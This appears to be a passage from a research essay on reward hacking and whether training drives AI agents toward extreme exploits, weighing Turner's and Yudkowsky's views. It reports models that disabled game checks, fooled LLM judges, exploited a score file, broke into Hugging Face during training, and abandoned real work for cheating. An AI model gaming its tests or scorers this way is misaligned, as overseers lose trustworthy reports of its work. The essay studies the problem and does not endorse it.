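The reply does seem to limit Turner's argument. The argument gives a reason to expect that trained agents won't look for flaws in their own scoring rules, but it doesn't show that other people will judge the agents' honest efforts to be right. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment are a small example, since they read as sincere attempts at the exercise and still earned full marks.

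People still disagree about how much a small mismatch matters once the agent becomes very capable. Turner imagines two people obsessed with diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white, and expects that superintelligent versions of both would still make diamonds. If most mismatches are like that, stronger search does little harm. But in Yudkowsky's example of smiling faces, the easiest thing to produce that fits the concept is worthless to the person who had it in mind. The experiments here cannot show which kind of mismatch is typical, because they measure what a policy does and not the concepts behind it.

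### Can gradient descent reach a distant optimum anyway?

The 2025 forum post *Superintelligence’s goals are likely to be random* takes nearly the opposite view of training. It mainly argues that any sufficiently capable AI will seek high reward during training to protect whatever goals it has, so training could not shape those goals. In support, it suggests that gradient descent may be good at reaching distant, optimal regions regardless of the path it takes.

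Grokking is evidence that what looks like a leap to a distant solution can be gradual. In grokking, a small network first memorizes its training examples, so it gets all of them right but fails on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new examples jumps from near zero to near 100%. Researchers who examined such networks found that the general solution had been growing since the start of training, in the same weights as the memorized answers, but was too imprecise to affect the output until late in the run.

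*Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms* explains how this could happen. Suppose the loss, the quantity training reduces, is f(x) + g(y), where x and y are different combinations of weights. A gradient step lowers both parts at once. If f is much steeper at first, an observer will notice only the progress on f, even though y is already moving toward the solution that training will eventually reach. A designer who tries to trap training in a wide, harmless valley could therefore fail.

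This is a good reason not to treat a flat accuracy curve as proof that nothing is changing, but it doesn't show that the path is irrelevant. In grokking, every small improvement in the general solution along the path lowers the loss a little. The network also receives the correct answer to every training example, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning gets information only about the answers it tries. Turner drew this distinction when a commenter asked how language models learn the meanings of words.

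The score-file exploit from the shop example shows what happens when the slope points the wrong way. Let a be the probability that the policy looks for the file, and c the probability that it then completes the exploit. An ordinary reply earns 5 points, an unfinished attempt 4, and a finished one 10, so the average reward is

5 − a + 6ac,

and its slope in a is −1 + 6c. With c at one in a million, the distant maximum does contribute to the gradient, but it pulls with a strength of 0.000006 against a push of 1 in the other direction. Looking for the file becomes worthwhile only once c exceeds one sixth. The post on superintelligence's goals says it is unclear how general the lesson of grokking is, and exploits like this one are a likely place for it to fail.

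### Weak agents and advanced ones

Short paths in small agents are little evidence for or against edge instantiation, because Yudkowsky expected weak agents to show mild versions of the problem. Suppose someone who believes the hypothesis would have given results like the Lego arm's a 90% chance, and a skeptic would have given them 95%. Someone who started with 50% confidence in the hypothesis should then drop to about 49%. The results are stronger evidence against the cruder claim that training will reach the maximum of whatever objective is chosen.

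A trend across capability levels would be more informative than any number of examples of weak agents, but the evidence for one is mixed. The two sizes of policy in the reward-model experiments overoptimized about equally. Larger networks did worse on five of the nine flawed rewards in the traffic, epidemic, game and insulin simulations. Language models trained to reason exploited their tasks more often than their predecessors in all four pairs compared. However, a policy can exploit its task more without moving further from its ordinary behavior, and nobody has measured how that distance changes with capability on a fixed task.

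Short training paths can also lead to distant exploits. Planning helps with honest tasks, so training can improve it gradually, rewarding every step. An agent that plans well can then work out an exploit within a single attempt, including steps that would each have lowered its score if training had scored them separately. Training never had to move its weights toward that particular exploit. Turner suggested in a footnote that the key factor may be how much of an agent's computation while it runs is search. By that standard, the agents that broke into Hugging Face after unusually long reasoning are better evidence about advanced AI than the boat is, though only one such incident has been investigated in detail.

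### When the starting policy is broad

A starting policy that can already do many things has more exploits close by. Gan and Isola (2026) looked for useful models by adding random noise to pretrained weights. Good solutions to tasks such as school math or chemistry were so rare around a small model that finding one required a directed search like gradient descent, but so dense around a large model that random sampling was enough.

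These were solutions to legitimate tasks, and exploits may be distributed differently. But if exploits are similarly dense, a small change to a large language model can produce a far wider range of behavior than a small change to an untrained policy steering a boat. An exploit can therefore come within reach of training without becoming any less strange or harmful. The closeness of exploits to the starting policy is reassuring only if that policy stays close to conduct that people would accept.

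Broad pretraining also makes honest solutions easier to reach. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, patterns that fooled the judge did not spread on problems the policy could usually solve. Pretraining also makes some extremes more accessible than others. It supplies tricks that people have written about and used, such as ending a program before its tests run, but any text about molecular smiley faces in its training data doesn't bring a model closer to making them.

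### Small exploits that take over

An exploit can be quite ordinary in each instance and still appear in nearly all of a policy's answers. The clearest example is Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to disable the check in the Countdown game and cheated in 85% of answers under normal sampling. When Khalifa and colleagues had it always choose its most probable next word, the figure rose to 96.3%. They suggest that training on examples followed by reinforcement learning had concentrated the model on one stereotyped response. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to change the target without any examples, cheated about 60% of the time under both methods.

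Cheating also displaced real work. Some models turned to it once their arithmetic stopped improving, and others abandoned correct solutions they had been producing.

This partly supports Russell's remark about unconstrained variables. The objective doesn't restrict the share of answers that cheat, and training pushed that share close to its limit. But the cheating stayed simple, and anyone who read a few dozen answers would have seen it. A weird solution that nobody could recognize as weird would be much harder to catch. These runs are therefore good evidence that training can make a known kind of behavior extremely frequent, but weak evidence that it invents extreme kinds of behavior.

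Even the extreme frequency isn't guaranteed, since Zhang's wrong programs kept roughly the same share throughout training.

### Exploits that training never found

If a known loophole remains unused at the end of a run even though the policy tried the exploit many times, that is evidence of resistance under those conditions, because training had chances to reinforce the exploit and didn't. Lyu and colleagues give an example from a run in which they had blocked another pattern. They predicted that the policy would exploit a fake system message, but the judge accepted that message only 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the policy's answers in general. The message offered almost no advantage and did not spread.

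If a policy hardly ever tries an exploit, its failure to learn that exploit mostly reflects the length of the run. When Lyu and colleagues trained a policy without planted examples against one of their most vulnerable judges, only 5 of its 76,800 answers matched any of the 14 patterns. In their main runs, an exploit took off after collecting between 234 and 804 rewarded answers. Even if the judge had accepted all five, the policy would have needed 18,000 steps at that rate to collect 300 accepted answers, and the run lasted 300 steps. They also built a judge that accepted any answer without a box around it, and the policy began to exploit it at step 150, after about 300 accepted answers. The same training could therefore find a loophole when the exploit was common enough.

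EleutherAI hoped to turn this reasoning into a safety test. If an exploit's probability is many orders of magnitude too low for it to appear among the answers sampled in a run, the run is very unlikely to produce a model that uses it. But EleutherAI's early estimates of these probabilities were orders of magnitude too low. Without better estimates, it can't tell whether cheating was rare in its own reinforcement learning runs because the model was resistant or because the runs were too short to find the exploits.

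Repeating a run helps less than one might expect. Deng and colleagues ranked eight training recipes by how soon cheating became dominant, using five runs of each. Rankings from two different sets of five runs had a correlation of only 0.67. Zhang adds that stable behavior doesn't rule out changes in the weights too small to show up in samples, and grokking is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

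### What each side should have expected

Edge instantiation predicts that exploits will become common under pass/fail rewards, even though an honest solution can earn full marks. The agent in Yudkowsky's cauldron example goes to extremes for a tiny gain in its chance of success. A model that solves a fifth of its problems has much more to gain from an exploit that always passes. The same reasoning predicts less cheating on easy problems, as Lyu and colleagues found. But any account in which training reinforces whatever earns reward predicts this too, so the finding doesn't favor edge instantiation in particular.

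Turner's account better fits the order in which exploits appeared. If reward strengthens what a policy already does, which exploit spreads first should depend on both how often the policy tries it and how much reward it earns. Exposure, the product of the two, identified the first pattern to spread in every main run where a policy exploited a judge. Someone who held Turner's 2022 view should have been more surprised by the agents in July 2026, which put enormous effort into learning how their scorer worked.

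Better exploits did not always replace worse ones, although they eventually should if gradient descent reaches the best solution whatever the path. The better exploit won out in six of Lyu and colleagues' runs, but in another the better pattern disappeared from the policy's answers and the worse one stayed. In hide-and-seek, the hiders kept their small fort when the better one became too large for them to discover. Defenders of the view can say that these runs were too short, but then they need to say how much training would be enough.

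An experiment could separate these positions. Researchers would build a task with a known best exploit that the starting policy almost never samples, and they would penalize every partial attempt at it. They would then train policies for much longer than usual, some with little room to reason and others with a lot. Turner's account implies that the policies with little room to reason would keep missing the exploit, while the forum post's view implies that they would eventually find it. If only the policies with more room to reason found it, that would support Yudkowsky's expectation that the danger grows with an agent's own ability to search.
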